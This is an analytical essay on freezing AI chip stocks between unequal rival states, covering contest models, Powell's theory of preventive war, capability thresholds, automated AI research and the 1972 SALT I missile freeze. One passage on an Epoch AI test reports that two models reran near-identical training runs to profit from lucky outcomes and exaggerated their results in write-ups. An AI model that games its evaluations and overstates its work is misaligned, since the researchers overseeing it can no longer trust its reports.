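The shift in power has to be larger than the saving from peace. If war destroys a fifth of the benefit, A's chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points at once. If war destroys a tenth, a rise of just over 11 points is enough. Powell shows that the same mechanism explains preventive wars, surprise attacks by a side that fears being struck first, and wars over territory that would strengthen whoever gets it.

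Under the ratio form, a freeze with equal gains passes this test because A's chance is always 10/11, so Δ is zero and B gains nothing by attacking early. An unequal gain has only a modest effect. If B receives every new method six months late, the ratio of effective compute rises to 17.3 and A's chance rises from 0.91 to 0.95. That shift would justify a war only if the war destroyed less than about 4% of the benefit.

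Under the difference form with k at 0.1, A's chance of winning rises by 23 percentage points in the first year. If a year counts as one period and B is almost perfectly patient, B prefers war when war would destroy less than 18% of the benefit. This limit falls to 15% if B discounts each future year by 5%. By the second year B has only 6 points left to lose, so the danger of war is greatest at the beginning. With k at 0.01, the largest jump is again 23 points, but it comes in the third year. B might be comfortable signing an agreement, see little change for two years, and then face a sudden decline.

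A can gain at most about 23 points in one year from a tripling of efficiency, whatever the value of k. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, the maximum is about 38 points, and B could prefer a war that destroyed as much as 28% of the benefit. Faster algorithmic progress therefore makes a freeze on chips more dangerous if the difference form is right.

The freeze does not remove the shift in power towards A, but the shift would be larger without it. If both chip stocks had kept doubling while methods tripled in efficiency, the absolute gap would have grown from 9 to 54 in the first year. With k at 0.1, A's chance of winning would have risen by 28 points, enough to make B prefer a war that destroyed up to 22%.

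B can still lose a great deal from a shift that is too small to cause a war. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the benefit, so B never wants to fight. In the difference form, the least B would accept on the first day is 23% of the benefit, the share it would expect from a war. That minimum falls to 5% after a year and almost nothing after two. A could demand more in each new round of talks without breaking the freeze. In the ratio form, B's minimum stays at 7%.

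The negotiators may also disagree about whether the ratio or the difference form is right. Powell's condition assumes that both sides know the odds. If A's analysts use the ratio form and B's use the difference form, then on the first day A puts its chance of winning at 91% and B puts its own at 29%. If war would destroy a tenth of the benefit, A insists on at least 82% of it and B on at least 26%. These demands total at least 108%, so no division can satisfy both. The talks therefore fail, even though neither side is bluffing and even if power never shifts.

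Powell describes another motive for war. A country might be able to deter its rival indefinitely but find the expense worse than the risk of fighting. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or dictatorship, and wondered whether the country had a duty to start a war at the best moment. A freeze spares both sides the cost of buying ever more chips, so it weakens this motive even if the growing gap strengthens the other motive.

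Better methods could also make a contest more attractive to both sides. In Hirshleifer's example, two equal rivals compete for a prize worth 100 units of effort, and k is 0.04. Neither has any reason to commit resources if the other doesn't, because a first unit of effort would raise its expected winnings by no more than one unit. If each unit becomes three times as effective, a side gains by committing resources when the other commits none. Ewerhart finds that such a change can turn peace into open conflict, with both sides attacking unpredictably. But this assumes that each side gives up no more for a unit of effort than before. Under a freeze, using a chip for military work means giving up the civilian work it could have done, so if better methods triple the value of both, the incentive doesn't change.

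*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) notes that economic shifts large and rapid enough to cause a preventive war are exceedingly rare, which offers some reassurance about how often Powell's condition holds. But this is weak evidence about a quantity that triples in a year, because economies seldom grow that fast.

### Forces that wear each other down

The case for the ratio form is strongest for battles between forces of similar quality. In equations that Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies firing at them. If 10 units meet 1 of equal quality, the larger force destroys the smaller and keeps the square root of 10² − 1², or about 9.95 units. If 270 meet 27, it keeps about 269. The survivors are 99.5% of the original force in both cases, so multiplying both forces by the same factor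 changes neither the winner nor the proportion lost. Hirshleifer treats this as the ratio form with an infinite exponent, since the larger force always wins.

Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, tested the ratio and difference forms on 315 seventeenth-century European battles. The ratio form predicted the winner in 67.6% of them and the difference form in 65.4%. The ratio form's small advantage was clearer on a statistical measure that also scores the accuracy of the predicted probabilities. Hwang calls the conclusion tentative.

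Hwang also fitted a formula that includes both forms. It raises each side's effort to the power 1 − ρ and then applies the logistic curve to the difference between the two results. The formula is the difference form when ρ is 0 and becomes the ratio form as ρ approaches 1. Hwang estimated ρ at 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, which is consistent with the ratio form and hard to reconcile with the difference form.

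Even so, the estimate of ρ is too imprecise to predict the effect of a freeze. Suppose A's chance starts at 10/11 and efficiency triples each year for three years. With ρ at 1.13, A's chance falls to 0.82. If ρ is two standard errors lower, A's chance rises above 0.99, and if ρ is two standard errors higher, it falls to 0.59. The range is this wide because effort grows 27-fold, so even small departures from perfect scale invariance have large effects.

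The exponent isn't stable either. Hwang found a value of 0.70 for the seventeenth century and 3.42 for 188 observations from the Second World War. If only each side's largest project counts and A's has twice the compute of B's, A's chance of winning is 0.62 with the first value and 0.91 with the second. The Second World War data contain only ratios of combat power, so Hwang couldn't use them to test the difference form.

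The military value of soldiers may also be a poor guide to that of compute. Hwang cites the military scholar Stephen Biddle, who argues that how armies use their forces largely decides modern wars and can make superior numbers almost irrelevant. If he is right about soldiers, whom generals have studied for centuries, any formula for the military value of effective compute deserves considerable suspicion.

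### Research races

The ratio form has a more exact justification in some research races. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Baye and Hoppe in which each firm pays for a number of independent experiments, each experiment produces an idea of random quality, and the firm with the best idea wins. If A runs 10 experiments and B runs 1, the best of the 11 ideas is equally likely to come from any of them, so A's chance of winning is 10/11. If A runs 270 and B runs 27, A's chance is still 10/11.

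A freeze with equal gains would then leave B's chance of winning each race unchanged. The argument holds only if the experiments are independent and equally promising. If A's researchers learn from each failure, their 270th experiment is more likely to succeed than their first, and A's chance is higher than 10/11. The model also assumes that only the best idea counts. B would have much worse odds in a weapons programme that needs a hundred separate advances than in a race for one.

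### Saturating a defence

Some contests fit neither form. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe use simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks to show that when both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at low levels of investment and the defender at high levels. According to an article in War on the Rocks, more searching at first helps a cyberattacker find flaws that the defender has missed, but eventually the defender finds them all and the attacker has none left to exploit.

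For example, suppose a freeze is in place and B's software has 100 unknown flaws. A and B each use all their effective compute to search for these flaws, A to exploit them and B to repair them. A side with E units of effective compute has a 1 − e^(−E ÷ 30) chance of finding each flaw. In the last column, B attacks similar software that A defends.

| Year | Flaws A can exploit in B's software | Flaws B can exploit in A's software |
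|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 2 |
| 1 | 57 | 4 |
| 2 | 70 | 1 |
| 3 | 41 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The ratio of effective compute stays at 10 and the absolute gap keeps growing, yet B's position worsens for about two years and then improves until B is safe. B's negotiators would therefore want protection for the early years more than a guarantee that lasts for decades. However, the numbers are invented, and B becomes safe only if no new flaws are introduced. If AI also writes new software faster than anyone can check it, the supply of flaws keeps growing and B may never become safe.

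B does worse if its defence has a fixed capacity. Suppose B's staff can investigate 100 suspected intrusions a day, and A can launch 10 a day per unit of effective compute. With 10 units, A reaches B's limit on the first day. A year later, with 30 units, it exceeds that limit by 200 a day. B's own effective compute, and therefore the ratio of A's to B's, is irrelevant unless B can use its compute to investigate. The outcome depends on how far A's attacks exceed B's fixed limit, so this case is closer to the difference form.

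### Economic output and other sources of strength

Money helps states win wars. In *Who wins wars?*, Federle, Rohner and Schularick examined more than 700 disputes between states and used changes in commodity prices, which governments couldn't control, to isolate the effect of extra revenue. Windfalls substantially raised a country's odds of winning, largely because they increased military spending. According to a press release on idw, a German science news service, an increase in military spending equal to 10% of GDP raised the chance of success by 32 percentage points.

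This is good evidence that resources matter, but it doesn't show whether the ratio or the absolute gap matters. Ten per cent of GDP is a different sum for every country, and an increase in one side's spending changes both the ratio and the gap. To tell which matters, researchers would need cases in which both sides' resources grew by the same proportion, as they would under the freeze.

The reassuring result for the ratio form also has a weakness when we consider economic output. It treats effective compute as each side's entire effort, but governments also have factories, soldiers and ordinary workers. Suppose each economy produces 100 units of output without AI, and every unit of effective compute adds 1 more. Let A's chance of winning be its share of the combined output, which is the ratio form with an exponent of 1.

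| Year | A's output | B's output | A's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 101 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 130 | 103 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 190 | 109 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 370 | 127 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 910 | 181 | 0.83 |

The ratio of effective compute stays constant, but power still shifts towards A because the part of the economy in which A leads by ten to one is overtaking the part in which the two are equal. A's largest yearly gain is 11 points, in the third year. Under Powell's condition, a shift of that size would make B prefer war if the fighting destroyed less than about 10% of the benefit.

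The shift depends on AI adding to existing strength. If shared progress instead made every factory and soldier on both sides more effective by the same factor, the factor would cancel and A's chance would not change. In practice, AI probably does some of both. A model that helps pilots fly better multiplies the strength of an existing air force, while a fleet of autonomous drones adds to it. A constant ratio is therefore more dangerous for B when AI replaces people and equipment than when it makes them more effective.

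## When a threshold matters more than the gap

A government sometimes cares most about whether either side can do a particular thing at all. Suppose a model needs 100 units of effective compute in training before it can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. If each side trains with its whole stock and efficiency triples every year, A reaches this threshold after 2.1 years and B after 4.2, even if neither adds a chip. Only A has the capability during the 2.1 years in between. When B reaches the threshold, the absolute gap has grown to 900 units, but both sides can break into these networks.

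A side crosses the threshold after ln(threshold ÷ chip stock) ÷ ln(annual growth factor) years. For B, this is ln 100 ÷ ln 3, or 4.2 years. While growth is steady, the interval between the two crossings equals the time lag, wherever the threshold lies. If the capability takes 1,000 units instead of 100, A crosses after 4.2 years and B after 6.3, so A still has it alone for 2.1 years. This is useful because nobody knows in advance how much effective compute a new capability will take.

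Other assumptions change the dates considerably.

| Assumption | A crosses (years) | B crosses (years) | A has it alone (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency triples every year | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Efficiency rises tenfold every year | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| No freeze, so chip stocks also double every year | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| B gets each new method six months late | 2.1 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Five companies split A's chips equally | 3.6 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
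| The multiplier rises by only 2 each year | 4.5 | 49.5 | 45 |

The freeze delays A's crossing by about 10 months and B's by about 19. Both sides get more time to prepare, but A then has the capability alone for longer. If the freeze also slows research as much as in the last row, B waits almost 50 years. B does much better in the row with five companies, but only until A pools those companies' chips.

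### How capabilities spread while the leader stays ahead

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less compute over time, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of compute yields more performance over time, so the actors with the most compute keep reaching new levels first.

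Both effects appear in the running example. Reaching the 100-unit threshold takes 100 units of chips on the first day, 3.7 after three years, and 1 after 4.2 years, when B reaches it. A small company with a hundredth of B's chips reaches it after 8.4 years. By then A has 100,000 units of effective compute and may have crossed several further thresholds that nobody else has reached.

The access effect can be large. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of that fall, but better algorithms alone halved the compute required about every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

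Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that each actor's spending on compute stays constant, that everyone has the same access to improvements, and that each actor can use only the models it trains itself. They then relax all three assumptions. The largest investors have increased their spending fastest, which widens their lead. They have also become more secretive. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. But smaller actors can pay to use a leader's models, download them if the leader releases the weights, or steal them.

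A freeze on chips would make the first assumption roughly true by agreement, but it wouldn't affect the other two. If B stole A's model on the day A crossed the threshold, B would have the capability after 2.1 years instead of 4.2. A's computer security therefore matters as much to the crossing dates as its tenfold advantage in chips.

Pilz and colleagues also point out that most thresholds are gradual. Language models went from incoherent to fluent text quickly but continuously. If a model's success rate at breaking into networks rises from 10% at 50 units to 90% at 200 units, A takes about 15 months to get from 50 to 200. An agreement that refers to "the day A crosses" would need to specify a test and a score.

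The two effects suggest a way to defend against dangerous capabilities. Heim and Pilz's shorter account, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, calls the time between a leader's discovery of a capability and its spread to others a critical period. A leader can use this period to warn governments and build defences, for example by having its best models find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Even if its models stop improving in any way that matters, the leader can still run more copies of them.

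This defense doesn't work equally well everywhere. Pilz and colleagues warn that a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. Their argument also treats the leaders as defenders and the followers as the main source of danger. B might instead see A as the threat, since for two years A could break into B's networks while B still lacked similar models to find its own flaws.

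### Enough, dangerous or decisive

A country with fewer nuclear weapons than its rival can still deter an attack if the weapons that survive it could do unacceptable damage. Suppose B has 100 missiles and needs 20 left after a first strike to do that much damage. If B has hidden 30 where A can't find them, it can deter A whether A has 300 missiles or 3,000.

An AI capability can be sufficient in the same way. If 100 units are enough for B to find and repair every serious flaw in its software, then after 4.2 years B's safety from break-ins doesn't depend on the ratio or the absolute gap. B needs to know when it will cross that threshold and whether it can protect itself until then. The time lag matters only because it determines how long A can exploit flaws that B can't yet find.

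But B's force could stop being enough without B losing any missiles, for example if A's AI helped it locate 20 of the 30 hidden ones. When the level B needs depends on what A can do, the ratio or the gap matters again. B has a tenth of A's effective compute, so however far efficiency rises, B will always have enough if its defences need a twentieth of A's and never have enough if they need a fifth. If B instead has to stay within 50 units of A, it fails after about 19 months.

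Some capabilities, such as designing a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, would be dangerous in anyone's hands. For these, what matters is when each actor crosses the threshold and how many do, not the ratio or absolute gap between them. Hampton (2025) draws this distinction for American export controls in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* Shared algorithmic progress need not defeat controls meant to keep China behind, but better algorithms could undermine controls meant to keep China from reaching certain capabilities at all.

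Hampton uses the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, as a rough stand-in for a dangerous level. Hampton suggests that China might reach the equivalent within a few years without advanced chips. If efficiency triples every year, a developer limited to 10^25 operations would match the threshold after 2.1 years. Other dangerous capabilities may need far less compute. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. They think similar biological tools could play an important part in developing weapons. A freeze on national chip stocks would hardly delay anyone building a model of that size.

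With dangers of this kind, the time lag limits how long A can hold back on its own. If A stopped at the threshold and B kept going at the same rate, B would reach it 2.1 years later. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk from superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, therefore favours an international agreement such as its Plan A.

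B has most to fear from a threshold that would give the first side to cross it a permanent advantage. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 defined a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. In this case the time lag matters most, because A has to use its advantage before B gets the same capability. The ratio matters because it helps determine the lag, and the absolute gap has no separate effect.

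A decisive threshold would also make the shift in power happen all at once, and Powell's model treats such shifts as a cause of war. Suppose A's chance of winning would jump from 50% to 95% when it crossed the threshold, and stay there. If B is very patient, it would prefer to fight before then unless war destroyed at least 31% of what the two sides are competing for. A freeze postpones the crossing, but it also gives B a rough deadline for acting.

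### When AI does the research

So far, both sides have usually had the same multiplier. That becomes less likely if AI systems take over research, because A can run ten times as many AI researchers. Better methods then let each side run more researchers on the same chips, and they find still better methods. In the model of research on a fixed stock, experimental compute limited progress. Putting each side's effective compute, K × M, in its place gives

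growth rate of M = c × (K × M)^λ ÷ M^β

As before, λ is how much extra research helps, and β is how quickly ideas become harder to find. The ratio r = λ ÷ β is the return on research. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

Suppose λ is 0.3, B's efficiency initially triples every year, and each side keeps its discoveries secret. A has ten times B's chips, so its initial rate of progress is 10^0.3, or about twice, B's rate, and its efficiency initially rises about ninefold a year. The table shows the ratio of effective compute after three years, first for this running example and then for a case where the larger side starts with only twice B's chips.

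| Return on research (r) | Ratio after 3 years, starting from 10 | Ratio after 3 years, starting from 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 266 | 4.3 |
| 1.5 | 8,300 | 6.7 |

When the return r is below 1, the ratio eventually settles at the starting ratio raised to the power 1 ÷ (1 − r). With a return of 0.5, a ratio of 10 rises towards 100, and a ratio of 2 towards 4. With a return of 1 or more, the ratio has no limit in this model. With a return of exactly 1, A reaches the 100-unit threshold after about a year and B takes 4.2 years, so A has the capability alone for more than three years.

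All of this assumes that discoveries stay secret. If both sides shared every discovery, the ratio would stay at 10, although both might cross the threshold much sooner.

The return is hard to estimate precisely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts it at 1.07 for a single developer with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. If two secretive rivals both had a return of 0.45, a ratio of 10 would grow to about 66 and then level off, whereas at 1.07 it would keep growing.

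Tadepalli adds a second condition for progress that accelerates indefinitely. AI must become able to do a larger share of research tasks, as well as become more efficient. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only the range of tasks grows, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more work. The estimated return for the second condition is 3.45, so efficiency looks like the tighter constraint, but the interval around that estimate also extends below 1. Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. They hold in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth, so measuring efficiency better would help more than measuring anything else in the model better.

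The main reply is that Tadepalli's model leaves out AI researchers' need for chips to run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses two models to estimate how easily research labour can replace compute. Labour and compute are good substitutes in the baseline model, but hardly substitutes at all in the model that allows for the growing size of the experiments that leading developers need. If the second model is right, extra AI researchers would mostly wait for chips.

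Such a bottleneck would slow both sides, but A would still progress faster because it would have ten times as many chips for experiments. If experiments depend on chips alone and A keeps the results secret, the ratio settles at 10^(1 + r). For a return r of 0.5, that is about 32, compared with 100 when AI researchers speed up their own work. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, similarly argues that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage" because a developer with more chips can run more experiments. Anthropic uses this to argue for tighter export controls, but B would have just as much reason to worry about it under a freeze.

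Owen and Bye directly tested for Epoch AI whether models can invent training methods (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, October 2026). They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to improve on a strong existing method. They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for the extra time it took, apparently by borrowing from older work. Fable's method produced no improvement.

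Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones, and their write-ups exaggerated their results. A human researcher would have had to check everything. Newer models still couldn't match the human method, even though they had probably learned about it during training, so the models struggled to carry out ideas as well as to come up with them. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies and points out that most benchmarks test narrow tasks with easily checked answers.

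These results are evidence against full automation in autumn 2026, but AI can speed up research without inventing whole methods. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes Sol doing a substantial piece of development work from fairly vague instructions. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. Owen and Bye tested only one kind of invention, and they stress how quickly the models are improving. B would be unwise to assume that its rival's AI will remain poor at invention throughout a freeze lasting several years.

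### Whether a lead of months could be decisive

Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser, puts America's AI lead over China at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Yet Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that whoever leads on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will have a decisive military advantage.

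A short lead could matter a lot if research accelerates at a threshold. For example, two sides might have equal chips, with one six months ahead, and crossing the threshold might make research ten times as fast. In the six months before the follower crosses, the leader would make five years of ordinary progress and multiply its efficiency by 243. Once the follower crosses, it speeds up too, and the lag is still six months. But the leader now has 243 times as much effective compute and six months to use it. If research only doubles in speed, perhaps because experiments need chips, the leader's advantage is only threefold.

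Sceptics doubt that armed forces could use even a large advantage so quickly. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls a lead of three to six months effectively meaningless militarily, because armies take years to absorb AI. Armies need clean data, secure equipment and systems that still work when an enemy cuts the internet connection. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a slightly better model becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also decide wars. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, predicts that AI will provide some decisive advantages, but says that a lead may often be too small and fleeting, and that bottlenecks and countermeasures will limit it further.

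Anthropic disagrees about the delay. It expects a government to be able to field a new capability in finding software flaws or coordinating drones within weeks. To show how abruptly AI can change security work, it notes that Firefox's developers used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to fix more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. But repairing software is much easier than defeating an army. Even Anthropic, which sees the competition as having no finish line, wants a lead of 12 to 24 months.

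The two sides of this argument are mostly thinking of different weapons. A model that finds software flaws can be useful on the day it is ready, so six months might be enough to do serious damage through cyberattacks. Drones take longer because factories have to build them and soldiers have to learn to use them. A lead in cyberattacks would be decisive only if the damage also stopped B from recovering or retaliating by other means, which would probably be impossible if B's nuclear force survived.

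A freeze could weaken the sceptics' case by lengthening today's lag from months to a year or more. In the running example the lag is 2.1 years, long enough for an army to adopt at least some of the capabilities of A's models.

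## Choosing limits on chip stocks

Besides letting each side keep the chips it has, negotiators could set one ceiling for both sides, fix a ratio between the stocks, or cut both stocks by the same fraction or the same number of chips. The table applies these rules to the running example, with both sides sharing every new method and efficiency tripling each year. The last column shows how long B would then need to reach the level A has at the end of the third year.

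| Rule | A's and B's chips after 3 years | Ratio | Gap in effective compute after 3 years | B's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep present stocks | 10 and 1 | 10 | 243 | 2.1 years |
| One ceiling of 5, but B can't get more chips | 5 and 1 | 5 | 108 | 1.5 years |
| One ceiling of 5, and B builds up to it | 5 and 5 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Fix the ratio at 8 to 1, with A staying at 10 | 10 and 1.25 | 8 | 236 | 1.9 years |
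| Halve both stocks | 5 and 0.5 | 10 | 122 | 2.1 years |
| Remove 0.5 from each stock | 9.5 and 0.5 | 19 | 243 | 2.7 years |
| Cut both stocks to a third every year | 0.37 and 0.04 | 10 | 9 | B never gets there |

Halving both stocks leaves the ratio at 10 and halves the gap. Because efficiency takes about seven and a half months to double, each side also reaches any given level of effective compute that much later than under a plain freeze. A would cross the 100-unit threshold after 2.7 years instead of 2.1, and B after 4.8 instead of 4.2. A's negotiators will point out that A has to destroy ten chips for every one that B destroys, and B's will answer that A still has ten times as many.

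Taking the same number of chips from each side is the worst rule here for B, even though it sounds even-handed. If each gives up 0.5 units, A loses 5% of its stock and B loses half. The gap stays at 9 units, so an analyst who watched only the gap would see no harm to B. If each gave up a whole unit, B would have no chips left.

Under both contest formulas, halving both stocks leaves A with a lower chance of winning than removing 0.5 from each side does, but which cut changes A's chance depends on the formula. In the ratio form, halving leaves A's chance at 0.91, and removing 0.5 from each side raises it to 0.95. In the difference form with k at 0.1, halving lowers A's chance on the first day from 0.71 to 0.61, while removing 0.5 from each side leaves it at 0.71.

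A common ceiling helps B the most, provided that B can get the chips. A ceiling of 10 would take no chips from A on the first day and would allow B to add 9 units. If A kept its export controls and B's factories were slow, B might add none of them for a decade. B would therefore want the treaty to specify where the extra chips will come from. A ceiling of 1 would instead take away 90% of A's chips, and it is hard to see why A would agree.

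A fixed ratio limits B's stock relative to A's, but not the total. If A doubled its stock every year and B kept pace at 10 to 1, A would have 80 units and B would have 8 after three years. The gap in effective compute would be 1,944, the same as with no agreement. A ratio slows AI development only if the treaty also caps A's stock.

B might instead insist that the gap in effective compute never exceed 9. Both sides could achieve this by cutting their stocks to a third every year, because a third of the chips can do the same work once methods are three times as efficient. A would stay at 10 units of effective compute and B at 1, which would make B's tenfold disadvantage permanent. After three years both sides would have scrapped 96% of their chips, and B would never reach the level A had on the first day.

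A could also do all the cutting. If B kept its one unit, A would have to cut its stock to 4 units after one year, 2 after two years and 1.33 after three. Both schedules hold the gap at exactly 9. A treaty that specified only the gap would leave the parties to argue over who had to cut, and by how much.

### Replacing worn-out chips

These calculations assume that a unit of chips keeps the same computing power. But chips fail, and the treaty has to specify what may replace them. Suppose it limits only the number of chips, and both sides have halved their stocks. Each year, each side replaces a fifth of the chips it kept with new ones that are 2.3 times as fast, roughly the step from Nvidia's H100 to its B200. In just under four years, A is back at 10 units and B at 1. If B can get only chips as fast as its old ones, it stays at 0.5 units while A still reaches 10, so the ratio doubles to 20.

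Counting by performance would prevent this, since a side that installed one B200 would have to retire 2.3 H100s. But if performance is measured by arithmetic speed, as with H100-equivalents, a side could still replace its old chips with ones that have the same rated speed but run models much faster because their memory is faster.

A ban on all replacement would be simpler, but if 10% of A's chips and 20% of B's fail each year, the stocks fall from 10 and 1 to 7.3 and 0.5 after three years, and the ratio rises from 10 to 14. B would do better under a rule that allows replacement with chips no faster than the failed ones, but somebody would have to keep making outdated chips.

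### The missile freeze of 1972

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their unequal stocks of launchers for long-range ballistic missiles. This Interim Agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States had 1,054 silos on land and 656 launch tubes on submarines, a total of 1,710. The Soviet Union had 1,618 silos and 740 tubes, a total of 2,358, or 1.4 times as many. Either side could add some submarine tubes, but only by dismantling the same number of older launchers.

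The agreement set no limit on warheads. American engineers had already learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. These multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, let each launcher do more, much as a better training method lets each chip do more. If every missile on both sides had gone from one warhead to three, the Soviet lead would have grown from 648 warheads to 1,944, and the ratio of Soviet to American warheads would have stayed at 1.4.

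Events went differently because the Americans had MIRVs first. *The Origin of MIRV* dates the first American deployments to 1970 on land and 1971 at sea, and the first Soviet ones to 1975 on land and 1978 at sea. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, says President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, relied on MIRVs to offset the smaller number of American launchers. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the American lead in warheads would last as long as the agreement did, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs of their own.

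The table shows what happened next, adding together the warheads on land-based and submarine missiles. The figures are estimates from Norris and Cochran's *US–USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946–1989*, except those for 1981, which come from an earlier edition by Norris, Arkin and Cochran.

| End of year | American missile warheads | Soviet missile warheads | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
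| 1972 | 4,028 | 2,005 | 2,023 |
| 1974 | 5,768 | 2,227 | 3,541 |
| 1977 | 6,976 | 3,674 | 3,302 |
| 1979 | 7,232 | 6,003 | 1,229 |
| 1981 | 7,120 | 7,728 | −608 |

Kissinger's forecast was correct. When the five-year agreement expired in October 1977, the United States was still well ahead in missile warheads, and at the end of that year it had almost twice as many as the Soviet Union. Four years later the lead was gone. According to Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, the Soviet Union had begun closing the gap in the mid-1970s, when it was adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Kieninger considers the American policy self-defeating, and over the course of a decade it was. Better technology made up for having fewer launchers only until the Soviets, who still had more launchers, had the technology too.

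The year of the crossover is uncertain. American intelligence agencies didn't know how many warheads each Soviet missile carried, so Norris and colleagues assumed it carried as many as it could hold or as many as the arms agreements would count. The Defense Department's totals, which include bombers, still put the United States ahead at the start of 1981, by 9,000 to 7,000. The parties to a chip freeze would have a similar problem, since inspectors can count processors much more easily than they can judge how good the other side's methods are.

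The negotiators tried to limit replacement. The official text, in the National Academies' *Interim Agreement*, allows each side to modernise its missiles but not to enlarge its silos "significantly". Both delegations took this to mean by more than 10 to 15%. If that applied to both width and depth, a silo's volume could still grow by half. The Soviet delegation refused to define a "heavy" missile, so the Americans announced their own definition and said they trusted the Soviets to take it into account.

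The delegations also disagreed about allies. The Soviets declared that if other NATO members built more missile submarines, the Soviet Union could do the same, and the Americans rejected this claim. B could make a similar claim about chips owned by A's allies.

### The Jackson amendment and the Vladivostok ceilings

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted the talks with Moscow, complained that the agreement froze the United States at a 4 to 1 disadvantage in the weight its missiles could carry, and warned that the Soviets could now fill their extra capacity with warheads. Kissinger, in *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, called the complaint absurd. He argued that the Soviet advantage would have grown even faster without an agreement, and that the agreement stopped nothing the United States had planned to build.

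B's negotiators will hear both arguments at home. Kissinger compared the freeze with what would have happened without it, which is the right comparison while a freeze lasts. Jackson looked further ahead, to what the Soviets could do with their larger missiles once they had MIRVs, and the warhead counts after 1977 support his argument.

Jackson proposed an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The Senate passed it 56 to 35 on 14 September 1972, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress*. What had to be equal was never quite clear. *The Jackson Amendment* (2009), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, collects Jackson's explanations from that summer. At one point he asked for equal numbers of land-based and submarine missiles, at another for equal launchers with an allowance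 for payload, and later for a balance that included bombers. He insisted on numbers because "You cannot freeze technology," according to an article in the Congressional Record (1972).

President Ford and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings at Vladivostok in November 1974. The State Department's *Aide-Mémoire* limits each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, and to 1,320 missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs). By Norris and Cochran's count, the Soviet Union had 2,423 launchers and bombers at the end of that year and the United States had 2,106, excluding American bombers in storage. The larger side therefore had to give up about 1% of its force.

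Ford could get equality easily because the two forces were already close to equal, at about 1.15 to 1. A's chip stock is ten times B's, so any common ceiling would require A to destroy a large part of its stock, let B expand several times over, or do some of each.

The Vladivostok ceilings also did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, so two sides could comply fully and still differ by more than 3 to 1 in warheads. A side would have 3,960 warheads if each of its 1,320 missiles carried three, as the American Minuteman III could, and 13,200 if each carried ten, as the later American MX did.

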